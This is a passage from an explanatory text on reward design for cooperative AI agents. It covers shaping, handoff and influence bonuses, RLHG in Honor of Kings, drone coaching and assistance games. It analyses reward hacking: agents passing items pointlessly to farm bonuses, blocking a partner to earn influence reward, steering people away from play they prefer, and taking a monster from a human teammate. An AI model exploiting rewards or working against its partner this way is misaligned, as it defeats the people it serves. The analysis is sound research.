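When two players learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the other does, so the guarantee applies to *Nash equilibria*, combinations of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged, no matter how many players receive it. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved the same result in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, and also showed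 that any other form of shaping can change the equilibria of some games.

### When competing is the best policy

This guarantee is a problem for a designer who wants to turn a competitor into a helper. In the earlier example from *Gathering*, an agent gained 5.25 apples by tagging its rival. Suppose the designer adds a potential of 100 to every state in which the rival is in the game. Without discounting, the agent loses 100 when it tags the rival and gets 100 back when the rival returns. It is still 5.25 apples ahead, however large the potential. To make tagging a bad choice, the designer has to penalise it without returning the penalty later, which changes the objective.

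*Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) reports an experiment that shows the value and limit of potential-based shaping. Two players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 4 and the other got 0. Players could remember the previous round, so a player who defected could expect the other to respond, and cooperation could therefore be an equilibrium.

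The researchers gave one learning agent potentials based on a cooperative strategy and paired it with an ordinary learning agent. Its typical score was about 2.8 points per round, the same as without shaping, but it had fewer bad runs. In the worst quarter of runs, the agent averaged 2.3 points or less with shaping and 1.5 or less without it. The shaping helped the two agents find a cooperative equilibrium that already existed.

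When the partner always cooperated, however, the shaped agent learned to defect and scored 3.97 points per round, the same as the agent without shaping. Its early bias towards cooperation disappeared once it learned that defecting earned more. A person who trusted such an agent unconditionally would presumably be exploited too.

When a game has several equilibria, shaping can strongly affect which one agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where the first of two agents could choose a safe reward of 9 or take a risk. If it took the risk, the agents got 10 for choosing matching actions and −10 otherwise. Without shaping, they learned to coordinate on the reward of 10 in 72 percent of runs. With potentials that favoured coordination, they did so in every run. With potentials that favoured mismatched actions, they never did. Instead of learning to mismatch, they settled for the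 safe 9, which was also an equilibrium of the original game.

The researchers then replaced the potentials with ordinary bonuses, including 30 points for reaching the state where the agents had failed to match. Failing to match now earned a net 30 − 10 = 20 points, so the agents learned to do it.

### Paying for each handoff

*Overcooked* agents often train with bonuses for individual recipe steps. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) lists the default rewards in one software version of the game. The team gets 20 points for each delivery. A player also gets 5 points for collecting a finished soup, and 3 points each for adding an ingredient to a pot or fetching a dish that the team needs. Without such bonuses, a new agent might have to complete a whole recipe by chance before it received any reward.

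These bonuses can also make the agent compete with its partner. An agent that makes a three-onion soup alone earns 3 × 3 + 3 + 5 = 17 points in bonuses on top of the 20 for delivery. If its partner does the cooking, the agent gets only the 20, because the players share the score but not the bonuses. While the bonuses last, every onion the partner puts in a pot could therefore mean 3 fewer points for the agent.

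Developers sometimes reduce the bonuses during training, as the software's reference settings do. If the bonuses fall to zero, the agent finishes its training on the shared score alone. This removes the reward for taking over the cooking, but it would also remove any bonus for helping. A temporary bonus can lead an agent to try helpful behaviour, but once the bonus is gone, nothing rewards that behaviour if it lowers the score.

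Suppose a designer instead gives the agent a permanent bonus of 3 points for each handoff. A dish is worth 20 points and takes 40 steps. If the players pass one onion back and forth, with one handoff every 4 steps, they complete ten handoffs in that time and the agent earns 30 points. Even with three handoffs, making the dish earns 20 + 9 = 29 points, so the agent scores higher by never cooking.

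More generally, let *V* be the value of a dish, *T* the number of steps needed to make it and *m* the number of handoffs involved. If each pointless handoff takes *c* steps, a bonus of *b* makes passing more rewarding than cooking when

$$b\left(\frac{T}{c}-m\right) > V$$

The threshold in this example is about 2.9 points if each dish takes three useful handoffs, and 2 points if it takes none. Discounting lowers it further, because the handoff bonuses arrive throughout the 40 steps while the dish earns points only at the end. At a discount factor of 0.99, ten handoffs are worth about 24.5 points and a dish without handoffs about 13.5.

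The designer could close this loophole by rewarding only one handoff per onion, but then the agent might keep fetching new onions that nobody needs. Making the bonus potential-based would stop both exploits, but it would also remove any lasting reward for a useful handoff.

*Beyond Partner Diversity*, published in May 2026, tested a handoff bonus in three-player kitchens. An agent earned it when it put down an item and a teammate picked it up soon afterwards. The table gives average scores over 12 training runs, alongside an influence bonus that the researchers developed as an alternative:

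| Kitchen | Without either bonus | Handoff bonus | Influence bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105 | 48 | 156 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 177 | 108 | 196 |

In Pipeline, a handoff bonus cut the score by more than half, even though it should have been especially useful because ingredients have to pass along a chain of players. Results also varied greatly between runs. The researchers explain that some teams got stuck exchanging items, while others largely ignored the bonus.

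Urgun had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, design the bonuses. The model could read the game's code, study how agents behaved and test its ideas in a few complete training runs. It wrote six sets of bonuses, and a fixed rule selected the one that most improved the team's score across three kitchens. In two kitchens that the model had not seen, newly trained agents scored 58 and 53 percent more with these bonuses than with the default ones, although Urgun kept the default bonuses constant during training instead of reducing them.

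Selecting bonuses by the team's score should catch an agent that keeps passing onions around, because it delivers no soup. It wouldn't catch an agent that cooks everything itself and leaves its partner idle. The tests also used only teams of trained agents, so they included no human partner who could object to being left idle.

### Rewarding influence on a teammate

The influence bonus in *Beyond Partner Diversity* doesn't depend on a particular act such as a handoff. At each step, the method identifies the action likely to change the kitchen most, going by where the players and objects are and who is holding what. It then checks whether a teammate takes that action within the next four steps. One neural network predicts this from the current state alone, and another also takes into account what the agent has just done. For agent *i* in a team of *n* players, the bonus is

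$$r_i^{\text{inf}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\left(q_{ij}-\omega_j,\;0\right)$$

Here $\omega_j$ is the predicted probability that teammate *j* will take the action, and $q_{ij}$ is the probability after taking agent *i*'s move into account. Suppose an agent puts an onion on a counter, which raises one teammate's probability of taking the important action from 0.2 to 0.5 but lowers another's from 0.4 to 0.3. The bonus is (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15. The second teammate's decrease counts as zero, so the bonus does not penalise the agent for getting in that teammate's way.

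Even after the researchers multiplied the influence bonus by 5, it was only a few thousandths of a point per step. At 0.005 points per step, it would add 2 points over a 400-step game, a tenth of the value of one soup. This is enough to guide an agent early in training, when it rarely delivers anything, but seldom enough to justify giving up a soup. The bonus's small size may partly explain its advantage over the handoff bonus.

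With one learning algorithm, the bonus raised average scores in all 14 combinations of kitchen and team size, though often only slightly. It helped most where players had to complete a long series of steps before earning much. But in three of the six three-player kitchens, a standard self-play method without the bonus scored highest.

In the three-player Pipeline kitchen, increasing the limit from one step to four raised the score by 32 percent, because teammates need time to respond. Increasing it again to seven lowered the score by 32 percent. The researchers think a longer limit gives the agent credit for things its teammates would have done anyway.

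The agent that eventually played with people did not receive this bonus itself. The researchers used it to train five teams with different habits, and then trained a network to recognise which team the current play most resembled. The final agent got the game's reward plus a *steering reward* for moving the play towards the habits of higher-scoring teams:

$$Q_t = \sum_{m} p_t(m)\,S(m), \qquad r_t^{\text{steer}} = \max\left(Q_{t+10}-Q_t,\;0\right)$$

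Here, $p_t(m)$ is the probability that recent play resembles team *m*, and $S(m)$ is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two teams score 1 and 0.4. If the probability of resembling the better team rises from 0.3 to 0.6 over ten steps, *Q* rises from 0.58 to 0.76 and the steering reward is 0.18. The researchers halved this reward before adding it to the game's reward.

The steering reward resembles potential-based shaping, but it adds reward for improvements without subtracting any for declines. In principle, an agent could let the team's play get worse and then earn the reward again by improving it. Because the reward is small, this isn't worthwhile if it loses the team a soup.

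Thirty people took part in the human study. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other twenty formed ten teams of two people and one agent. Nobody was allowed to talk, and the game waited for every player before each step, so the agent had no advantage in speed. The researchers compared their agent with two others that had trained with a wide range of partners:

| Team and kitchen | Steering agent | First rival | Second rival |
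|---|---|---|---|
| One person, Pipeline | 251 | 217 | 174 |
| Two people, Forced Coordination | 479 | 435 | 423 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and they were the only such leads the researchers reported among six combinations of kitchen and team size. People generally rated the agent more favourably than its rivals, but in the larger teams they trusted the other person more than any agent.

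This is encouraging for teams with more than one person, which researchers have rarely studied. But the study with people tested the whole method, so the effect of the influence bonus can't be separated from the effects of training with varied teams and the steering reward, which also helped the final agent.

### Why influence is not the same as help

The idea goes back to Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded an agent whenever its action changed what other agents were likely to do next, whether or not the change was useful. Agent *k*'s reward was

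$$r_k = \alpha e_k + \beta c_k, \qquad c_k = \sum_{j\neq k}\sum_{a_j} p(a_j\mid a_k,s_j)\,\ln\frac{p(a_j\mid a_k,s_j)}{p(a_j\mid s_j)}$$

where $e_k$ is the ordinary reward from the game, $c_k$ is the influence reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. The term $p(a_j\mid a_k,s_j)$ is the probability that agent *j* takes action $a_j$ after agent *k* does $a_k$, while $p(a_j\mid s_j)$ is the average over everything agent *k* might have done instead. The inner sum, known as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are.

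Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in *Cleanup* and *Harvest*, where it led to significantly higher total scores than ordinary training. Simply letting agents see what the others were doing helped less. In one *Cleanup* game, an agent with this reward learned to move only when going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when there was an apple they couldn't see. Nobody had programmed this signal, which helped the other players.

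But the formula would reward obstruction just as much. Suppose an agent in a corridor is equally likely to step aside or stay put. If it steps aside, its partner goes to fetch onions with probability 0.9 and otherwise turns back. If it stays put, the probability of fetching onions is 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the influence reward for stepping aside is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37$$

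The reward for blocking the way is also 0.37, because it changes the partner's behaviour by the same amount in the opposite direction. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others without cooperating, and that the result may depend on the game and the weight of the influence reward.

The newer bonus would improve on this if the action it tracks is picking up an onion. Stepping aside would then earn 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and blocking would earn nothing. But the method selects the action that changes the kitchen most, which may not be the one the person wants. If that action were adding a tomato to a pot, an agent could earn the bonus by blocking the way to the onions, much as the path-blocking agent did to raise its score.

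Jaques and colleagues suggest that rewarding influence through messages avoids the problem. In a second experiment, agents could send each other symbols with no fixed meaning, and they earned the influence reward when their messages changed what others did. The agents receiving the messages learned to act only from the game's reward, so they could ignore any that didn't help them score. In *Cleanup*, the best results came when the part of the network that chose messages was rewarded only for influence.

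This safeguard depends on the listener having time to learn which messages to trust. The agents had millions of steps, but a person meeting an unfamiliar assistant may have only a few minutes and may follow bad advice because it sounds confident. The safeguard also protects only what the listener's reward includes. Messages that help a person score could still lead them away from the part of the game they enjoy.

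There is still a good argument for wanting an agent to have some influence over other players. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) points out that an agent that is simply generous can achieve little unless others are generous too. People who took the prosocial agent's coins in McKee, Bai and Fiske's experiments benefited from this weakness. The paper describes other methods that discourage free-riding by using rewards and punishments to change what other players earn. This may be reasonable among programs competing for apples, but it would be hard to call an assistant helpful if it withheld help until its user behaved differently.

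Steering can also cause milder harm, even when nobody is punished. *Beyond Partner Diversity* warns that a steering agent could disrupt cooperation between the people on its team, or pursue the task at the expense of what they prefer. This might happen because the paper's steering reward ranks the teams in training by score alone. If a person likes to play in a way that resembles a low-scoring team, the agent earns more by getting them to stop.

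## Rewarding only what the agent adds to the human's results

A designer could reward the agent for the partner's results rather than for influence, after subtracting what the partner would have achieved anyway. Gao and colleagues, whose example of the coin behind the obstacle appeared at the start, tried this in *Honor of Kings*. They retrained an agent that had competed with its human teammates, which makes theirs the most direct test of whether a new reward can turn a score maximiser into a helper.

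### An agent that takes the monster

*Honor of Kings* is a battle game between two teams of five, made by Tencent, the researchers' employer. Each player controls one of more than 100 heroes. Heroes kill monsters for resources, fight opposing heroes and attack defensive towers. A team wins by destroying the crystal in the other team's base.

The researchers started with *Wukong*, an agent that plays as well as the top 1 percent of human players. It had trained only with other agents as teammates. Its reward included 4 points for destroying the enemy base, 1 for killing an opposing hero, −1 for dying, and small amounts for gold and for attacking monsters. The reward had no term for what a human teammate wanted.

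In one game, a participant went for a monster, and the Wukong agent competed with them for it and took it. In another, a participant headed for one side of the map to start a fight, but the agent ignored them, and the participant achieved nothing there.

To find out what people wanted, the researchers asked 30 experienced players to vote for up to five goals, choosing from eight options or adding their own. The most popular goal was a high MVP score, the game's rating of how valuable a player was in the match. It got more votes than winning. The other goals in the top five were taking part in team fights, getting more highlights and collecting more resources.

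The researchers then wrote a *human reward* for the four personal goals:

| Goal | What earns the human reward |
|---|---|
| High MVP score | 1 for a kill, 1 for an assist, −1 for a death, 0.3 for hurting an opposing hero, up to 3 for staying healthy |
| Participation | up to 1 for taking part in team fights |
| Highlights | 2 for killing two or more opponents in quick succession |
| Resources | 1 for a temporary power-up or a healing item |

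### Adding the human reward to the agent's own

One version of the agent simply had this reward added to its own, so it maximised

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t + \alpha\,G_t^H\right]$$

where $G_t$ is the return from the agent's original reward, $G_t^H$ is the return from the human reward, and $\alpha$ works like a partner weight. The researchers set it to 2. For training and the first tests they used a human model called *JueWu-SL*, which also plays at the level of the top 1 percent.

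Over 10,000 games, this simple-addition agent clearly improved the human model's results on all four goals, but its team won far less often. The agent followed the human model around for the entire game and neglected much of what a team has to do to win.

Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to credit assignment. A good player gets kills and highlights without help, but, as their conference slides point out, the human rewards go to agents that gave no assistance. An agent that happens to be nearby is rewarded, so it learns to stay close even when this achieves nothing.

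The reward itself may also have encouraged the agent to stay near the person. Going by the listed values, the agent earns 1 point for killing an opponent alone. If the agent and the person make the kill together, one gets the kill and the other an assist, so the agent earns 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 points, whoever strikes the final blow. A highlight for the person adds 2 × 2 = 4 points, as much as destroying the enemy base. These incentives would remain even if the agent could tell exactly whose action caused what.

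### Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain

The researchers' solution, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain* (RLHG), first measures how well the person does with the original agent. The researchers froze Wukong, had it play alongside the human model, and trained a network whose output, $V_0(s)$, predicts the human return from each state $s$. Training took 12 hours on a cluster with 288 graphics processors.

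They then froze the prediction and spent another 40 hours training the agent itself. The *human gain* of an action *a* in state *s* is the human return that follows it, minus the prediction:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t^H \mid s,a\right] - V_0(s)$$

A positive gain means the person does better than they would have done with Wukong. A second network learns the average of the positive gains in each state, and training skips this network's update whenever the gain is zero or negative:

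$$\hat\Delta(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s,a) \mid \Delta(s,a) > 0\right]$$

Finally, the agent becomes more or less likely to repeat an action according to

$$A(s,a) + \alpha\left(\Delta(s,a) - \hat\Delta(s)\right)$$

The first term, $A(s,a)$, is the *advantage* of the action for the original task, meaning how much better the agent's own return was than expected. The second term compares the human gain from the action with the typical gain from a helpful action.

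Suppose the person is approaching a monster, and their expected return with the original agent is 4. The new agent has three options and currently chooses each equally often. The positive gains are 3 and 1, so their average is 2:

| What the agent does | Person's return | Human gain | Gain minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the monster to the person | 7 | +3 | +1 |
| Follows the person without helping much | 5 | +1 | −1 |
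| Takes the monster | 3 | −1 | −3 |

Only leaving the monster gets a positive number. Merely following counts against the agent, even though the person does slightly better than with Wukong.

Training the agent only alongside the human model made it worse at winning, so half of its training games used teams of agents and rewarded only the original task. An extra input indicates which kind of game the agent is in. The agent also receives a summary of its partner's recent behaviour, so it can learn to anticipate the partner's goals.

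In the simulated tests, the RLHG agent improved the human model's results on most goals more than the simple-addition agent did, and its win rate fell only slightly. It still followed the human model more than Wukong had, but less than the simple-addition agent did. The researchers judged most of this following useful.

In tests, raising the weight $\alpha$ improved the human model's results but lowered the win rate. When $\alpha$ was too large, the team lost so often that the human model's MVP score suffered too. In a further test, the agent helped only when its estimate of the team's position was above a threshold, and otherwise played to win. Raising the threshold restored wins but reduced success on the personal goals, so a player or developer could choose the balance without retraining the agent.

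### Does the subtraction explain the improvement?

Like RLHG, the simple-addition agent already subtracted a prediction of the human return, but its prediction assumed the current agent as teammate instead of the original one. In the example, the person's average return with the current agent is (7 + 5 + 3)/3 = 5, so the simple-addition agent's advantages are +2 for leaving the monster, 0 for following and −2 for taking it. RLHG's advantages are each lower by 1, at +1, −1 and −3.

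A number subtracted from the return in this way is called a *baseline*. If it depends only on the state, it has no effect on the average direction of learning. Training moves the policy $\pi$ along $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the direction that makes action *a* more likely, in proportion to how good the action was. The baseline $b(s)$ contributes on average

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\;b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

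The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so the agent can't make every action less likely. Lowering every score by 1 leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and only the gaps affect the average update. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the same reason.

The two terms RLHG subtracts, $V_0(s)$ and $\hat\Delta(s)$, depend only on the state, so on average RLHG pushes the agent towards the same objective as simple addition does. If following the person everywhere is the best policy for that objective, RLHG gives the agent no reason to stop.

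The filter for positive gains would change this if it applied to the agent's own updates. The preprint by Gao and colleagues describes the filter as part of the policy update, but the published version mentions it only for the network that learns $\hat\Delta$. The detailed pseudocode in both versions updates the policy on every sample, so the filter affects the agent only by raising the baseline.

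This is probably for the best. If the policy update counted negative gains as zero, the agent would not be penalised for the person's loss when it took the monster. The gap between leaving and taking it would shrink from 4 to 3, so with $\alpha = 2$ the agent would take the monster whenever that raised its own return by more than 6, instead of more than 8. The filter would also reward gambling with the person's results. An action that leaves the person with either 0 or 8, with equal probability, is no better on average than the original 4, but its gains of −4 and +4 would average 2 once the filter turned the −4 into zero.

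The difference between the two agents must therefore come from how training works in practice. RLHG's baseline is never lower than the ordinary one, because an average of only the positive gains is at least as large as an average of all of them:

$$\left(V_0(s) + \hat\Delta(s)\right) - V_H(s) = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid\Delta>0] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta] \geq 0$$

Here $V_H(s)$ is the ordinary baseline, the person's expected return with the current agent. In the example, the two baselines are 6 and 5.

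A higher baseline can matter a great deal when an agent learns from few samples. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a simple agent to choose between three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting with a strong preference for the worst. They compared two baselines that made the updates equally noisy. With the lower baseline, the agent quickly came to repeat whatever it had been choosing, and in some runs it settled permanently on the second-best option. The higher baseline made it less likely to repeat its recent choices, and it found the best option in every run, though sometimes slowly.

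This could explain what happened in *Honor of Kings*. Following a good player brings a moderate reward and is easy to discover, much like the option worth 0.7. In the example, trying that option doesn't change how likely the simple-addition agent is to choose it again, but it makes the RLHG agent less likely to do so. In the game, the simple-addition agent might have settled on following before it found anything better.

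However, the effect of a higher baseline depends on the learning algorithm. RLHG uses PPO, which reuses games from slightly older versions of the policy and limits the size of each update. With Wukong's settings, PPO generally ignores a sample once the action's probability has moved more than 20 percent in the direction its advantage favours. Because a higher baseline can turn a positive advantage negative, it can change which samples PPO ignores, so it no longer cancels exactly. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyses a different algorithm with similar limits and finds that a higher baseline makes the policy commit more, the opposite of what Chung and colleagues saw.

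Old data can prevent the cancellation even without such limits. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) show that shifting the baseline by a constant can make an agent more cautious about behaviour that is rare in its data. They analysed the training of language models, and nobody has worked out which of these effects would dominate in *Honor of Kings*.

Reduced noise is a weaker explanation, although it is the usual reason for using a baseline. In the example, RLHG's higher baseline makes the updates noisier, because the squares of its three numbers add up to 11, compared with 8 for the ordinary baseline. A frozen prediction might still be more accurate than one that must be updated as the agent changes. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) found that even the ordinary baseline can help mainly by making updates less aggressive, and that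 reduced noise could not explain its benefit in the algorithm the paper studied.

The choice of weight may also have mattered. The researchers chose $\alpha = 2$ after trying several values with RLHG, then gave the same settings to the simple-addition agent, which might have won more games with a smaller weight. The games with agent-only teams can't explain the difference, because both agents trained on the same mix of games.

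Earlier work gives reason for caution about new baselines. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) examined several methods whose reported improvements in learning had been credited to more elaborate baselines. They found that the baselines did not reduce noise in the usual test tasks, and traced the gains to small differences between the published code and the methods as described.

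The RLHG agent was still the better partner in simulation, but these issues make it hard to tell whether measuring human gain was the reason. A useful test would give the simple-addition agent an equally high baseline, set without reference to the original agent, and tune its weight separately. If it then did as well as RLHG, developers could skip the first stage of training.

### Results with people

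The 30 players from the survey also tested the agents. Half ranked in the top 1 percent of players and half in the top 30 percent, and all had played for more than three years. Each played 20 matches with four agent teammates, either all Wukong or all RLHG, without knowing which. The opposing team was always four Wukong agents and the human model. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions to make them comparable to those of very good human players.

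| Average result for the person | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, RLHG | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

All four personal measures rose in both groups. The increase in highlights was especially large, while the increase in resources was small compared with how much that number varied.

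The drop in win rate could be due to chance. If each group played half its matches with each type of agent, the percentages correspond to 78 and 70 wins out of 150 for the top players, and 51 and 45 for the others. That is 14 fewer wins in 300 matches, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. But the drop is probably real, because the simulated games also showed a small one and the reward can lead the agent to pass up some wins.

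People clearly preferred the RLHG agent. After each match they rated their teammates from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, RLHG | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable behaviour | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Help with personal goals | 2.94 | 4.14 | 2.10 | 3.50 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

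For the last two ratings, a score of 3 meant close to playing with human teammates. The top players found Wukong about as good as human teammates, while the others found it worse. Both groups rated the RLHG agent well above 3. One participant wrote that the RLHG agent "frequently helps me do what I want to do", and another that Wukong teammates "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

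When another participant went for a monster, the RLHG agent left it alone and the person took it. The network that estimates human gain gave this choice a positive value, which peaked when the person got the monster. The agent had learned not to compete in the same situation where Wukong had, although nobody had written a rule about monsters.

This is good evidence that a strong agent can give up some of its own success and become a partner people prefer. But the experiment compared only two agents. The researchers left out the simple-addition agent because it lost so many games, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people prefer RLHG to simpler ways of rewarding help. A Wukong agent with a hand-written rule to leave monsters to people might also have received better ratings.

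The instructions may also have influenced the ratings. They told participants that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, which probably made Wukong more disappointing. They also told participants to win as often as possible, but participants earned $5 per match and only $2 more for a win, so the lower win rate cost them about ten cents a match. Players in a ranked competition might mind losing more.

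The same 30 people had also chosen the goals by vote, and the agent used one human reward for everyone, so someone who mainly wanted to win got an agent that put considerable weight on highlights. *CollabBench* (2026) takes a step towards adapting to individual players by training a game partner with simulated players of different personalities. It rewards the partner both for completing the task and for how well each step suits the player's profile. The developer still has to describe those personalities, and the simulated players have to resemble real ones.

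### When the goal is the person's own skill

A higher MVP score doesn't mean the person played better. With the RLHG agent, players from the top 30 percent had a higher average MVP score than top players had with Wukong, 9.10 against 8.86. But they won only 30 percent of their matches, compared with the top players' 52 percent. The agent had improved their statistics, and the study didn't test whether any of the improvement would last without it.

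A person who wants to learn needs an agent with a different reward. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built one for simulated drone racing. The learner steers a drone through 12 gates while the coach corrects the steering. At each moment, the drone carries out a mixture of two commands:

$$a = \lambda\,a_{\text{expert}} + (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learner}}$$

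The expert command comes from a separate program that flies the course very well. The coach only chooses $\lambda$, the amount of help, for each of the two steering controls. If the expert's command is 0.8, the learner's is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the drone receives 0.2 + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.35.

An agent rewarded for fast laps would set $\lambda$ to 1 and fly the course itself. Wang and colleagues instead define the coach's reward as the *Value of Independence*, the return the learner would get if all help stopped now:

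$$r^C_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,r^{\text{task}}_{t+k} \;\middle|\; \text{no help from step } t \text{ onwards}\right]$$

Like human gain, the Value of Independence depends on what would happen with a different agent. But human gain compares how the person does with each of two teammates, while the Value of Independence measures only how they would do with no help. A coach can therefore earn more reward by letting the learner crash, if the crash teaches them something.

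Calculating this reward at every step would be very expensive, since it requires simulating a future in which the coach has left. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the coach on simulated learners with a known skill level $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and rewarded it for each change in skill:

$$r_t = \theta_t - \theta_{t-1}$$

They proved that if one coach makes the learner at least as likely to improve as another coach does at every skill level, it also does at least as well on average by the Value of Independence. The proof assumes that more skilled learners perform at least as well alone as less skilled ones, and that learners don't lose skill during training.

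The simulated learners steer almost at random when unskilled and more like the expert as they improve. They can gain skill after both successes and failures. If *p* is the chance of success with the coach's help, and $u_S$ and $u_F$ are the chances of improving after a success and after a failure, the overall chance of improving is

$$p\,u_S + (1-p)\,u_F$$

The researchers assumed that beginners learn most from success, while skilled learners learn more from their mistakes. Suppose a beginner's chance of improving is 0.3 after a success ($u_S$) and 0.1 after a failure ($u_F$). If help raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance of improving rises from 0.14 to 0.26. If these values are swapped for a skilled learner, the same help lowers the chance of improving from 0.26 to 0.14. The trained coach therefore gave more help to novices than to better pilots, and varied it sharply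 near the gates, where mistakes matter most.

The coach can't observe a real person's skill directly, so it estimates skill separately for each gate from how long the person takes to get there. It checks these estimates with regular laps in which it gives no help.

Thirty-three people, nearly all with little or no experience of flying drones, each trained for 15 laps, or about 40 minutes. They flew two laps without help before the training and two afterwards. One group had the new coach, another had a coach that reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and a third had an assistant that corrected the learner only as much as was needed to keep the flight safe. All three groups got the same kinds of spoken advice and visual cues.

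| Type of help | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| New coach | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fixed schedule | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Minimal correction | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

The group with the new coach improved most on both measures, and was also more satisfied and less likely to feel that the AI had intervened too much. But the p-values in the table only compare each group with its own earlier performance. When Wang and colleagues compared the groups directly, none of the differences was statistically significant (p between 0.09 and 0.16), which is unsurprising with 11 people in each group. The results therefore suggest, but don't establish, that this coach teaches better than the others, and a larger study could settle the question.

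No group practised without an AI, so some of the improvement may have come just from spending 40 minutes flying. The final test also came straight after training, so we don't know how much people would remember a week later. People controlled only the steering, while the program handled speed and height.

Still, this experiment measured how well people did after the agent stopped helping, which the *Honor of Kings* study didn't. The two rewards would often favour opposite behaviour. In a fight the person will probably lose, like the one in the *Dota 2* example, the human reward encourages the agent to save them, while a coach might let them lose. Before choosing the reward, a developer has to know whether the player wants to learn or to win, and that may change from one evening to the next.

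## Making the agent learn what its partner wants

With a partner weight, a bonus or a list of personal goals, the designer decides in advance what helping means, and the agent pursues that definition even when its partner wants something else. The designer can instead make the agent's reward depend on what its partner wants, without specifying what that is, and leave the agent to learn it during play.

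### A reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this idea as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. The original name refers to *inverse reinforcement learning*, an older technique that infers a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. This alone doesn't make a robot helpful. A robot that watches its owner every morning may correctly learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot's aim is always to get the person what they want, and it watches them to find out what that is.

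Formally, an assistance game consists of

$$\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible states, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. $\Theta$ is the set of goals the human might have, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward when the goal is $\theta$. $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The human knows the goal from the start. The robot starts with only the probability of each goal, and it observes the human's actions. Both players receive the same reward, so they try to maximise the same return.

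The robot therefore has no separate score to compete for. If it takes something the person needs, its reward falls by as much as theirs. Unlike the shared score in *Overcooked*, this reward depends on the person's own goal.

When a robot and a person share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn what the person wants, and the person has a reason to teach it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would conclude from the two staples that this person much prefers staples, and would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead gives up 0.02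 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

### A red wall or a blue wall

Suppose a person wants a wall that is either all red or all blue, and the agent considers the two equally likely. A block of the right colour earns 1 and a block of the wrong colour earns −1. Both players can place one block per step, and they act at the same time. The person starts building at once and never picks the wrong colour. The person's blocks earn the same whatever the agent does, so the table counts only what the agent adds in five steps:

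| What the agent does | Best case | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a colour and sticks to it | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Guesses once, then copies the person's colour | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Waits one step, then copies the person's colour | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Digs part of the foundation, then copies the person's colour | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last row assumes that the wall needs a foundation whatever its colour, and that one step of digging earns 1.

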